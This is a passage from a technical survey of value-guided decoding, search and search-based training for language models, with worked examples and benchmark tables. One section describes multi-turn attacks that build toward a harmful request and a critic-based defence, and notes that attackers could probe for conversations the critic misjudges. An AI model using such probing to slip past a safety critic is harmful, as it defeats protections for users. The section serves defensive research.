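Suppose the policy uses one unit of computation per token and the value model uses r units, where r is roughly the value model's size divided by the policy's. VAS then uses 1 + kr units per token if it scores k candidates.

| Method | Units per token | Guide an eighth of the policy's size | Guide of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network scores all tokens at once | 1 + r | 1.1 | 2 |
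| Tuned and untuned small models | 1 + 2r | 1.25 | 3 |
| Value model scores 20 candidates | 1 + 20r | 3.5 | 21 |
| The same, but only at a fifth of the tokens | 1 + 4.8r | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Majority vote over eight answers | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A network that scores all tokens at once is harder to train than one that scores candidates individually. Han and colleagues struggled with such networks because of the large vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues got one to work, but its accuracy on both maths tests was about one point lower than with individual scoring.

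The arithmetic also leaves out waiting time. The value model can score the 20 candidates together, but the policy can't continue until it has the scores. Eight separate answers, by contrast, can be generated in parallel. In tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, guiding every token instead of every fourth one took 2.7 times as long in summarization and 4.4 times as long in dialogue, for similar rewards. The value model also has to stay in memory during generation.

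In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) guide the policy only where its entropy is high, meaning that it spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Where one token has nearly all the probability, there are few likely alternatives to choose from. Across Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, the best results usually came from guiding 20% to 80% of tokens. Guiding about 20% matched choosing the best of eight complete samples, with around a quarter of the computation. Guiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens worked worse.

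Hu and colleagues also train their value model with an unusual loss, which moves the average of the estimates in a response towards the final reward, rather than each prefix's estimate, so that individual estimates can differ more. On an instruction-following test, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored an average of 1.81 without guidance, 3.13 with guidance from a value model trained with the usual loss, and 5.53 with the new loss. However, estimates of 0 and 2 fit a reward of 1 as well as two estimates of 1 do, so the loss no longer guarantees that any single estimate is an expected reward. The main judge was also a reward model from the same series as the one used in training, although a check with GPT-4o showed the same trends.

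### Errors that build up

An error in the value model can affect every token. Suppose the model scores a certain kind of phrase 0.05 too high whenever the policy could use it. At β = 0.1, plain guidance then multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^0.5, or about 1.65, each time. Over 20 such choices, this multiplies the odds of an answer that always uses the phrase, relative to one that never does, by about 22,000. An error shared by all the candidates cancels when the program rescales the probabilities.

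Strong guidance also takes the policy to unfamiliar prefixes, where the value model's estimates are less reliable and the policy can exploit their errors. Hu and colleagues found that stronger guidance often made answers worse when they applied it to every token, but that they could guide more strongly if they guided fewer tokens. Better estimates also help. When Han and colleagues tripled the training data, the value model's squared error fell from 0.85 to 0.68 and the average reward of the guided answers rose from 0.29 to 0.41.

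Entropy is only a rough guide to where errors matter. A policy can give high probability to a token that ruins the answer, and a method that skips low-entropy positions won't correct it.

### One guide for several policies

A small value model can guide a much larger policy, because judging a partial answer can be easier than writing one. A one-billion-parameter Q♯ model raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a three-billion-parameter one raised it to 64.1%. With the older Llama 3 70B, the gains were only about one point, and the accuracy of a majority vote over eight answers fell slightly.

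A value model can also guide policies it wasn't trained for. Mudgal and colleagues used theirs with two other PaLM 2 models without retraining it. Liu, Li and colleagues trained one on responses from a three-billion-parameter Llama model, then used it to choose blocks for models with one and eight billion parameters. Those models' rewards improved about as much as the original model's. Because values depend on the policy, this works best when the same continuations are better for each policy, even if the chances of success differ. The rewards in both studies measured qualities such as helpfulness. Transfer could still fail in maths, where a strong model may be able to continue from a step that a weak model can't.

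Users can change the strength for each request without retraining. When Han and colleagues rewarded short answers, the average length fell steadily as they increased the strength. They also combined rewards for three qualities of a summary by adding the value models' estimates. Adding works for plain values because the expected sum of several rewards is the sum of their expectations. Exact values don't add this way, so Q♯ would need to learn how the rewards vary together.

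### Models behind an interface

Guiding tokens requires access to the policy's probabilities, which many companies withhold or restrict. A value model cannot influence the choice of tokens through an interface that returns only text. In 2024, OpenAI's interface returned the five most likely tokens for GPT-3.5, which left a value model few options. Han and colleagues used these tokens to guide GPT-3.5 in searching for homes through an API. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3.5 succeeded 62.8% of the time alone and 84.5% of the time with a one-billion-parameter value model.

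In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) give the value model's estimates to the policy as text. Their value model is a network with two hidden layers. It takes numerical summaries of the situation, a proposed plan and a possible outcome, and estimates the probability that the plan will lead to that outcome. They trained it on recorded runs by weaker GPT-3.5 agents, including about 2,500 games and 2,500 conversations, using later points in the same run as the outcomes to predict.

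At each turn, GPT-4 proposes a plan and a language model lists two good and two bad outcomes. The value model assigns each outcome a probability, and GPT-4 can then revise its plan. In one conversation, GPT-4 proposed telling a sceptical donor about a charity's achievements. The value model gave an 11% chance that the donor would become interested and a 58% chance that the donor would stay unconvinced. GPT-4 then proposed offering financial reports instead.

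The tests covered shopping on the WebShop site, playing the bluffing game Avalon, and persuading a simulated donor to donate up to $2. The comparison methods included LATS, which searches through simulated futures.

| Method with GPT-4 | Fully correct purchases | Avalon games won | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| LATS with 30 simulations | 44% | 38% | $0.78 |
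| Value model gives one success estimate | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| Value model gives chances of four outcomes | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

Giving GPT-4 a single success estimate hardly helped, because it can't work out what to change from one number attached to one plan. A program that adjusts probabilities can compare such numbers across candidates. Each result comes from 100 runs, so the standard error of a difference in success rates is about seven points, and the lead over LATS could be due to chance. The speed advantage is clearer, since a decision took five or six seconds, compared with 46 to 62 for the strongest search methods built for WebShop and Avalon, although the WebShop one used a different language model. Each new task needs its own value model, and the method can only warn about outcomes that the language model lists.

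### A critic for safer dialogue

A program can also approximate the reward-with-penalty formula without using token probabilities, by sampling K complete candidates from the original model and picking one with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). As K grows, the distribution of the pick approaches π₀ · exp(Q/β). The factor π₀ comes from the sampling, because likely candidates appear more often.

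*Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) uses value models called critics to defend language models against users who work towards a harmful request over several turns. The language model first writes several guesses about what the user wants, and a critic's scores set how likely it is to keep each one. It then writes several replies based on the chosen guess, and another critic helps select one. The critics learned from simulated conversations in which a language model played either an honest user or an attacker, with rewards for safe replies and for helping honest users. They also estimate the rewards of later turns, so a harmless-looking reply that helps an attacker's next step can get a low score.

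In one test, critics built on a seven-billion-parameter model filtered GPT-5.4-mini's guesses about the user. On medical conversations, the share of attacks that GPT-5.4-mini resisted rose from 45.9% to 75.5%, while the share of honest requests it fulfilled fell from 99.0% to 96.2%. On a more general set of attacks, resistance rose from 48.3% to 71.3% with no loss of helpfulness. GPT-5.4-mini's own reasoning mode raised resistance by only two to four points. The best results used an additional critic that compares each guess with the worst one in the sample. Without it, resistance on the medical set was 58.1%.

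Belaire and colleagues prove that this selection never lowers the expected critic score, even with few candidates. This guarantees better replies only to the extent that the critic's scores are accurate, and attackers who know about the critic could look for conversations that it scores incorrectly. The method also must generate every candidate in full, so its computation grows with K, much as in best-of-N.

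## Searching over blocks of reasoning at inference

Guiding every token requires thousands of value estimates per answer, and an error in any of them can misdirect the policy. Searching over blocks requires far fewer. The policy writes several blocks of thousands of tokens each without guidance, and the search compares them and continues from the better ones. Mudgal and colleagues found that choosing between short blocks worked better than reweighting tokens, and Wang and colleagues later extended the idea to long reasoning with Value-Guided Search.

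### The algorithm

Their program generates up to N candidate blocks per round:

1. Divide the N candidates among several independent searches, which all start from the problem.
2. In each search, have the policy write two new blocks of up to 4,096 tokens after every prefix the search has kept.
3. Have the value model read each block and estimate V at its last token.
4. Keep the half of the search's candidates with the highest estimates and delete the rest.
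5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every remaining response is finished.
6. Pool the finished responses, add up the estimates behind each final answer, and return the answer with the highest total.

Responses stop at 16,384 tokens, so a search lasts at most four rounds. The table uses invented scores to show one round that starts from two prefixes, A and B.

| New block | Estimated chance of success | One search | Two independent searches |
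|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.30 | Delete | Delete |
| A2 | 0.55 | Delete | Keep |
| B1 | 0.62 | Keep | Delete |
| B2 | 0.71 | Keep | Keep |

A single search keeps both continuations of B, so if B is based on a misreading of the problem, every remaining response contains the same mistake. Two independent searches keep one continuation of each prefix, so they keep A2 and drop B1 even though B1 scored higher.

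The last step is a weighted majority vote. Suppose six responses finish. One gives the answer 17 and scores 0.90, two give 23 and score 0.55 and 0.50, and three give 8 and score 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. A plain majority vote returns 8, and best-of-N returns 17. The weighted vote returns 23 because its scores have the highest total, 1.05.

An AIME 2025 problem shows how the value model chooses between blocks. The problem asks for the sum of all positive integers n for which n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9). One block used the fact that the product leaves the same remainder as 39 when divided by n + 2, so n + 2 must be 3, 13 or 39, and the sum is 1 + 11 + 37 = 49. The value model gave this block a score of 0.998. Another block tried values of n up to 10, found only n = 1, and scored 0.395.

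### Results on AIME and HMMT

Wang and colleagues tested three DeepSeek reasoning models on AIME and on HMMT, a harder competition run by students at Harvard and MIT. They guided all three with the same 1.5-billion-parameter value model, which they had trained on continuations from the smallest of the three. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Generator and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
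|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, one answer | 28.2 | 22.4 | 13.9 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 1.5B, majority vote, N = 256 | 71.0 | 38.9 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 39.7 |
| 1.5B, weighted vote, N = 256 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| 1.5B, Value-Guided Search, N = 256 | 72.0 | 46.7 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 45.7 |
| 7B, one answer | 54.8 | 40.9 | 31.5 | 25.5 | 38.2 |
| 7B, majority vote, N = 128 | 77.1 | 56.5 | 34.7 | 33.8 | 50.5 |
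| 7B, Value-Guided Search, N = 128 | 82.2 | 59.4 | 42.8 | 41.1 | 56.4 |
| 14B, one answer | 72.4 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 36.5 | 49.8 |
| 14B, majority vote, N = 64 | 80.6 | 67.0 | 40.6 | 50.1 | 59.6 |
| 14B, Value-Guided Search, N = 64 | 86.7 | 59.6 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 61.0 |

With the smallest generator, search beat a majority vote by six points. Weighting the votes of complete answers, without any search, gained 3.5 of those points, so choosing between blocks added only 2.5. The choice of blocks also mattered in another test, where accuracy fell at every budget when the program picked blocks at random and used the value model only in the final vote.

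Best-of-N did worse than the weighted vote at every budget, and search brought no similar benefit when best-of-N made the final choice. A single overrated wrong response is enough to win best-of-N, but to win a weighted vote it has to outscore the combined total of all the responses that agree on the right answer.

With two older seven-billion-parameter scorers, Math-Shepherd and a process reward model from Qwen, search improved on the weighted vote by only 0.4 points. Their developers had trained them on much shorter solutions.

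Search beat majority voting by about six points with the 7B generator and 1.4 points with the 14B one. The 1.4-point lead is doubtful because Wang and colleagues used AIME 2024 to choose the version of the value model and tune the search, which may have inflated scores on that test. On the other three tests, the 14B generator averaged 52.5% with search and 52.6% with a majority vote, while the 7B generator still gained about six points. There is also no weighted vote to compare with for the larger generators, so we can't tell how much of their gain came from search.

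### Block length and the number of beams

In a test on AIME 2024 with blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens, blocks of 4,096 worked best at all three budgets tried. Shorter blocks did worse, probably because the chance of success changes little over a few dozen tokens, so errors in the estimates determine which block is chosen. A block of 16,384 tokens is a complete response, so there is nothing left to search.

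The prefixes that a search keeps are called beams. Beam width here means the number of new blocks written after each beam. With 256 candidates in one search, a width of 2 keeps 128 beams, while a width of 4 keeps only 64. A width of 2 was best at all five budgets tested, whereas earlier studies had favoured 4. Independent searches never did worse than a single search and helped most at large budgets. Both results suggest that keeping varied prefixes helps more than selecting more strictly for high estimates.

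### Counting the value model's computation

Wang and colleagues put the value model's overhead at 0.024% of generation for the smallest generator. Their appendix uses a standard approximation, in which a network performs two operations per parameter for each token. Generating 16,384 tokens with 1.5 billion parameters therefore takes

2 × 1.5 billion × 16,384 ≈ 49.1 trillion operations

The appendix underestimates the value model's compute. It replaces 16,384 with 4, the number of times the program calls the value model, and gets 12 billion operations, or 0.024% of 49.1 trillion. This counts only one token per score. The value model is a separate network and can't use the generator's internal results, so it has to process all 4,096 tokens of a block before it can score the last one. Over a full response it processes 16,384 tokens, which takes another 49.1 trillion operations.

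| Generator | Generating one response | Value model reading it once | Overhead | Overhead if it rereads the prefix for every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 49 trillion | 49 trillion | 100% | 250% |
| 7B | 229 trillion | 49 trillion | 21% | 54% |
| 14B | 459 trillion | 49 trillion | 11% | 27% |

The last column applies if the program doesn't store the value model's intermediate results between rounds. The four readings then cover 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 and 16,384 tokens.

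The increase in time is much smaller than these percentages. A network reads all the tokens of a block in parallel and loads its weights from memory once, whereas during generation it loads them again for every new token. Search may therefore add little delay, but the claim that it adds a negligible number of operations is wrong.

The correction matters little for the comparison with a weighted vote, which also needs the value model to read every response, so search keeps its 2.5-point lead at roughly equal computation. A plain majority vote needs no value model. To use less computation, search must match it with less than half as many candidates for the 1.5B generator, less than 82% as many for the 7B and less than 90% as many for the 14B. Wang and colleagues report that search matched majority voting at substantially smaller budgets, so some saving probably remains, though perhaps not with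 the 1.5B generator.

Search also shortened responses by about 12% on average, from 12,793 tokens to 11,219. However, training the value model took 128 H100 processors for 24 hours, or 3,072 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to generate its data.

A larger generator is often a better use of computation than search with a smaller one. A single answer from the 14B model was right 49.8% of the time. The 1.5B model with search reached 45.7%, using about 55 times as many operations as that single answer, including the value model's. A majority vote over 64 answers from the 14B model beat the 7B model with search, 59.6% to 56.4%, with fewer operations. Searching with a small generator therefore makes sense mainly when there isn't enough memory for a larger one.

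### PPO-MCTS

Tree search keeps its earlier options and can return to one when the current path looks unpromising, whereas beam search can't return to a prefix it has deleted. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) built such a tree using the critic from PPO training, which developers usually discard. Their method, PPO-MCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search that helped AlphaGo beat the best human Go players.

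Before writing each token, the program runs 50 simulations. A simulation starts at the current prefix and moves down the tree, at each point choosing the token with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where N(s) counts visits to the prefix, N(s, a) counts visits to the prefix plus token a, and c sets how much to explore. When the simulation reaches a prefix it hasn't visited, the critic estimates the value there, and the program updates the average Q of every choice on the path. After 50 simulations, it picks the next token according to how often the simulations visited each option.

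One prompt began "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", and the task was to continue it in a positive tone. The policy's most likely next token was "bad", but the search chose "person". Suppose that after 16 visits to this prefix, "bad" has a probability of 0.6, 11 visits and a Q of 0.2, while "person" has a probability of 0.1, 4 visits and a Q of 0.7. With c = 1, their scores are 0.2 + 0.6 × 4/12 = 0.4 and 0.7 + 0.1 × 4/5 = 0.78, so the next simulation explores "person".

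PPO-MCTS raised the share of continuations with the requested tone from 52% to 87% for positive tone and from 65% to 91% for negative tone. Choosing the best of 50 complete samples barely changed either figure. The two methods need similar computation, since one generates and scores 50 texts and PPO-MCTS is roughly 100 times slower than ordinary sampling. However, the critic also chose among the 50 samples, so the poor result may mean only that it was bad at judging finished texts. A reward model might have chosen better.

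Gains elsewhere were smaller. Average accuracy on five question-answering tests rose from 58.7% to 59.1% when the method generated background knowledge for the questions. In a chatbot test, replacing the critic with the reward model in the search tree gave slightly lower rewards than ordinary sampling, which supports using a model trained on partial text.

Searching a tree of tokens suits short texts. At 50 simulations per token, a response of 16,384 tokens needs about 819,000 simulations, each with a pass through the policy and another through the critic. Reusing parts of the tree avoids some of these simulations. Models trained with GRPO also have no critic to reuse for the search.

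### A*-Decoding

*A\*-Decoding* (Chatziveroglou, 2025) searches over reasoning steps and always extends the most promising prefix found so far, wherever it is in the tree. The method adapts A\*, a classic algorithm for finding shortest routes. On a map, A\* ranks each point by the distance travelled plus an estimate of the distance left, and it finds the shortest route as long as the estimate never exceeds the true distance.

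A-star search ranks partial paths by the distance travelled plus the estimated distance remaining, but a piece of reasoning has no natural measure of distance. Chatziveroglou sets the remaining distance to h = 1 − r, where r is a process reward model's score between 0 and 1. When a step raises the score, the fall in h is added to the distance travelled, so the total stays the same. When a step lowers the score, h rises and the distance travelled doesn't change, so the total rises by the size of the drop. The search therefore ranks prefixes by the sum of all the drops in score since the start.

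As a result, the search can extend a path with a lower score than another. Suppose the initial score is 0.5. One path moves to 0.9 and then 0.8, and another moves to 0.55 and then 0.6. Their totals are 0.6 and 0.5, so the search extends the second path. The guarantee of finding the shortest route doesn't ensure a correct answer, because r doesn't measure a real distance to one.

The experiments compared the search with 64 complete samples, using a seven-billion-parameter process reward model and Qwen3 models with their thinking mode off. The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and the average number of tokens generated per problem.

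| Generator | One answer | Majority vote | Best-of-N | A*-Decoding | Tokens, best-of-N | Tokens, A*-Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.6 | 38.4 | 51.4 | 64.4 | 30,783 | 35,365 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 65.0 | 72.6 | 76.4 | 35,150 | 37,567 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.2 | 78.4 | 85.2 | 83.0 | 38,558 | 28,307 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 33,344 | 23,037 |

Search helped the weak Llama models most. With the Qwen models, it was slightly less accurate than best-of-N but generated about 30% fewer tokens. Particle filtering, which randomly resamples partial solutions in proportion to their scores, reached 64.0% and 77.0% with the two Llama models. Most of the gain on those models therefore seems to come from selecting partial solutions rather than from the A* rule.

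Best-of-N beat majority voting with all four generators, whereas majority voting had beaten the scorers in the first trials by Zhang and colleagues. This may be partly because the scorer here was often much larger than the generator. The size difference also makes token counts a misleading measure of computation. A seven-billion-parameter scorer performs seven times as many operations per token as a one-billion-parameter generator, so majority voting could use eight times as many samples as best-of-N for the same computation.

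### When a tree is worth building

Unlike beam search, tree search can return to an earlier option, and it can average many later estimates so that one bad estimate does less damage. These advantages matter when an answer involves many decisions and the evaluations are reliable. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly finds that tree search works best where a program can check the result, as with unit tests for code or numerical answers in maths. With such checks, studies routinely report gains of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

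Wang, Song and colleagues note that tree search often needs more than ten times as much computation as greedy decoding. Tree search also uses graphics processors inefficiently, because the processors work fastest on large batches of similar text and a tree grows unevenly.

Tree search may not improve results when the scorer is unreliable. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin and Pleiss (2025) found that tree search guided by a process reward model gave no statistically significant improvement over best-of-N, despite the extra computation. The reward model estimated values poorly and became less reliable deeper into the reasoning. Monte Carlo tree search and beam search did better than the other search methods they tried.

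More search can even make results worse. Each additional candidate is another chance for a bad prefix to get a high score by luck. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows that this becomes more likely as the reasoning gets longer. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found that value-guided search lost its advantage as the number of samples grew and eventually did worse than methods without search.

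For long mathematical reasoning with a learned value model, beam search is a better starting point than tree search. With blocks of 4,096 tokens, the search can choose between continuations at most three times before the response ends, so a tree would have little to explore. Tree search is more promising for programming, where tests can check each attempt, or for short texts with a good critic.

### Stopping weak traces early

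By 2026, there were alternatives to search besides sampling many complete answers. Several methods stop sampling, or stop individual responses (often called traces), when more tokens seem unlikely to help.

Adaptive Consistency, a 2023 method, generates answers one at a time and stops when the leading answer is unlikely to lose its lead. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) points out that such a method must still finish every trace it starts, even those going badly. *Funnel of Thoughts* instead identifies wasteful traces from their text and cuts them off. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) objects that generating answers in sequence also gives up the speed of parallel generation.

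Many sampled traces are redundant. *DeepPrune* (2025) compared all 120 pairs among 16 traces per problem and found that, on average, more than 80% of pairs ended in the same answer. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) avoids some of this repetition by writing one trace first and branching from a point within it. This matched ordinary majority voting while using 7% to 30% fewer tokens and 38% to 57% less running time. Later branching points often worked better than early ones.

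*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents Gambit, which combines pruning with search. Gambit starts 256 traces and regularly replaces the 16 lowest-scoring ones with new branches from the 16 highest-scoring ones. A small two-layer network computes the scores from the generator's hidden states, so no second language model has to read the text. This largely removes the overhead that Wang and colleagues undercounted. A trace can't branch until it is 12,000 tokens long, because early scores are too noisy. The final answer comes from a weighted vote.

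The table shows percentage accuracy on HMMT 2024, where the gains were largest, with millions of tokens per problem in brackets. DeepConf stops traces when the model's confidence falls too low. STEP uses the same scorer as Gambit and deletes the weakest trace when memory runs out, but doesn't replace it.

| Generator | Majority vote | DeepConf | STEP | Gambit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 50.8 (7.6) | 58.3 (4.3) | 61.7 (4.0) | 65.0 (3.0) |
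| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 55.8 (8.5) | 60.0 (4.3) | 63.3 (4.2) | 65.6 (3.1) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 56.7 (5.4) | 57.5 (2.9) | 56.7 (2.8) | 58.3 (1.7) |

For the first two generators, pruning with STEP accounts for most of the improvement over majority voting, and branching adds two or three points. On the other four benchmarks, Gambit's lead over majority voting ranged from 0.8 to 5.8 points. Yang and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that Gambit strictly dominates the other methods. With the 8B generator, DeepConf scored half a point higher than Gambit on graduate-level science questions, and both DeepConf and STEP used fewer tokens on AIME.

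Gambit finished more than twice as fast as ordinary parallel sampling but only about as fast as STEP, even though it used fewer tokens than STEP in many tests. It saves tokens by reusing prefixes, but more of its traces run to full length, and users have to wait for them.

These methods make plain majority voting an outdated baseline. Wang and colleagues didn't test Value-Guided Search against them, so how it compares with a sampler that stops weak traces early is unknown.

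### Changing what the model samples

Pruning and search can only choose among ideas that the policy produces. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, try to widen that choice. One model lists up to ten concepts, such as a theorem or a strategy, that might help with a problem, and another model writes answers based on each one.

An earlier version of this idea had reportedly outperformed repeated sampling. Labiad and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 combinations of Qwen2.5 models and found that the repeated-sampling baseline had sampled from too few tokens. At each step, it used only the most likely tokens that together made up half the probability. When they raised this threshold to 95% and also raised the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, concept guidance did worse than repeated sampling in 24 of the 25 combinations.

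They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning to propose concepts that helped a frozen 32-billion-parameter model. They tested it on 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed to solve in 128 earlier attempts each. In 128 new attempts per problem, the larger model solved 19.0% of them at least once with ordinary sampling and 39.2% with concepts from the trained model. The concept model also helped a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that it had never trained with.

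These figures count a problem as solved if any of the 128 answers is right, so they apply directly only where there is a way to identify the right answer. A value model could help identify it, so the two approaches are complementary, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

The failed replication is also a reason to be careful about baselines for search. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek's recommended sampling settings throughout, which were less conservative than the ones Labiad and colleagues criticized. Wang and colleagues didn't report whether other settings would help majority voting.

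### Models that already backtrack

Backtracking should make choosing between blocks less useful, because it brings the values of good and bad prefixes closer together. Suppose a block leaves the chance of success at either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Using a perfect value model to pick the better of two blocks raises the average from 0.5 to 0.65. If the generator then learns to rescue half of the attempts that would have failed by backtracking, the two values become 0.6 and 0.9. The same choice now raises the average from 0.75 to 0.825, which is half the earlier gain.

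The results above partly fit this. Value-Guided Search's lead over majority voting almost disappeared with the 14B generator, and A*-Decoding beat best-of-N only with the weaker Llama models. But neither result isolates the effect of backtracking. The three DeepSeek generators used with Value-Guided Search were all reasoning models, the larger ones had smaller budgets, and the value model was trained on continuations from the smallest one. In the A*-Decoding tests, the Qwen3 models had thinking mode turned off.

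Other evidence suggests that backtracking often fails to rescue reasoning models from a bad start, as *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) argues. On one AIME 2025 problem, Yang and colleagues found that 6.2% of 64 independent traces reached the right answer. When they paused the traces midway and generated 64 continuations of the highest-scoring one, 87.5% were right. On another problem, the share rose from 1.6% to 39.1%. They chose these problems because they were hard, so the typical gain is much smaller, but the generators failed to recover from most of their bad prefixes.

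Backtracking can also be wasteful. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), a model trained on search traces learned to write long but ineffective reasoning, and did better when its training traces skipped some intermediate steps. Revising an answer also doesn't replace independent attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a majority vote over separate attempts did better than a sequence of attempts in which the model could see its earlier ones. The comparison used two 14-billion-parameter models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME 2025.

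Search can also help after further reinforcement learning. It still improved on both kinds of vote after Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5B generator with PPO. But no experiment with Value-Guided Search or Gambit used a generator above 14 billion parameters. A fair test on a stronger model would need a value model trained on that model's own continuations and a weighted vote over complete answers as the baseline.

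## Training the model on what value-guided search finds

Search at inference improves one answer but doesn't change the policy, so the model has to search again for the next question. If developers train the policy to imitate what the search found, the improvement lasts. The better policy then generates better candidates for the next search, and the cycle can repeat.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) described this loop for the board game Hex, with a slow tree search as the expert and a fast neural network as its apprentice. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which started from random play and reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go.

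### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, use one network with two outputs. Given a position, it produces a probability p for every move and a value v, the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, guided by p and v. The share of simulations that tried each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. The program picks a move according to π and continues until the game ends with result z. It then trains the network to reduce

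(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · ln p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search visits them 100, 600 and 100 times. The targets are each move's share of the visits, 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125, and after training the network will favour the second move before any search begins. This is a richer signal than a policy gets from GRPO, because every move receives a target, including moves the program didn't play.

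Training on search results works only if the search is better than the network. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough for the current policy.

### Continuations that nobody can list

AlphaZero's chess network has an output for each of 4,672 encoded moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. A language model can't have an output for every possible sequence of tokens, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. PPO-MCTS avoids this problem by treating each token as a move, but this approach is practical only for short texts.

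The usual solution is to let the policy write a few candidate blocks and search only among those. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) describes how to plan over sampled actions in this way. How the program chooses the candidates matters a great deal. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a policy assigns three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third move wins, so the policy wins 20% of the time. A search that examines the two most probable moves never considers the third and always loses. Training on its choices would make the policy worse, even though every value in the search is exact. If the search instead draws two candidates independently from the policy and keeps the better one, it wins whenever at least one draw is the third move, which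 has a probability of 1 − 0.8² = 36%.

### TS-LLM

The first close adaptation of AlphaZero to language models was TS-LLM, which Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*. TS-LLM repeatedly searches for solutions to the training problems, using the current policy and a learned value model. After each search, it trains the policy to imitate the solutions that ended correctly, then trains the value model on all the solutions, right and wrong.

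Feng and colleagues ran one round of this loop on GSM8K with a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model. Accuracy without search rose from 41.4% to 47.9%. Accuracy with search rose from 51.9% to 56.5% after both the policy and the value model were updated.

But a much simpler method, sampling 100 ordinary solutions per problem and imitating the correct ones, reached 47.5%, only 0.4 points less. One likely reason is that TS-LLM, unlike AlphaZero, doesn't use the search's probabilities as training targets. It imitates whole solutions with correct answers, and checking the final answer filters ordinary samples just as well. Search had a larger advantage when a small GPT-2 model was trained to write replies that a reward model scored highly. Imitating the search's replies raised the average reward from 0.39 to 1.87, compared with 1.16 for imitating the best ordinary samples. PPO reached 2.53, but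 it used many rounds of updates and TS-LLM used only one.

The learned value model was useful during search itself. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with GPT-3.5, instructed to judge each step, accuracy fell from 52.5% to 45.8% on GSM8K and from 64.8% to 21.0% on the Game of 24, where the task is to combine four numbers into 24. Considering only a few candidate steps can also greatly reduce accuracy. On the Game of 24, one search method scored 41.6% with up to six candidates at each point and 74.5% with up to 50.

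### DeepSeek's failed attempt

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried repeated rounds of search and training before settling on GRPO without search. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that a tree search could treat each step as a move. A pre-trained value model guided the search. The team then trained both the policy and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

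DeepSeek gives two reasons why this didn't scale. First, there are far more possible texts than chess positions, so the team limited how far the search could extend each node, which could leave the model stuck in local optima. Second, DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model accurate enough for the policy to keep improving. The value model guides every step of the search, so its errors affect all the text the policy trains on.

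AlphaZero had an advantage because it could learn its values from 44 million games of chess. R1-Zero's entire training run had about 5.3 million rollouts, each of which took much more compute to produce. DeepSeek published no scores for its attempt and cautions that the failure doesn't show the approach can't work. It found that tree search can still help at inference with a pre-trained value model, but it had difficulty making the policy and the value model improve each other.

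### Direct Value Optimization

A search tree contains more information than its best solution. It also has an estimated value for every step it visited, including the bad ones. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, train the policy on these values. Their starting point is the relation that also gives two small models an implicit value: the log-ratio between the best policy and the original one, multiplied by β, equals a step's gain in value. Direct Value Optimization (DVO) takes the gains from the search tree and trains the policy to reduce

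[ β · ln( π(step) / π₀(step) ) − ( V after the step − V before it ) ]²

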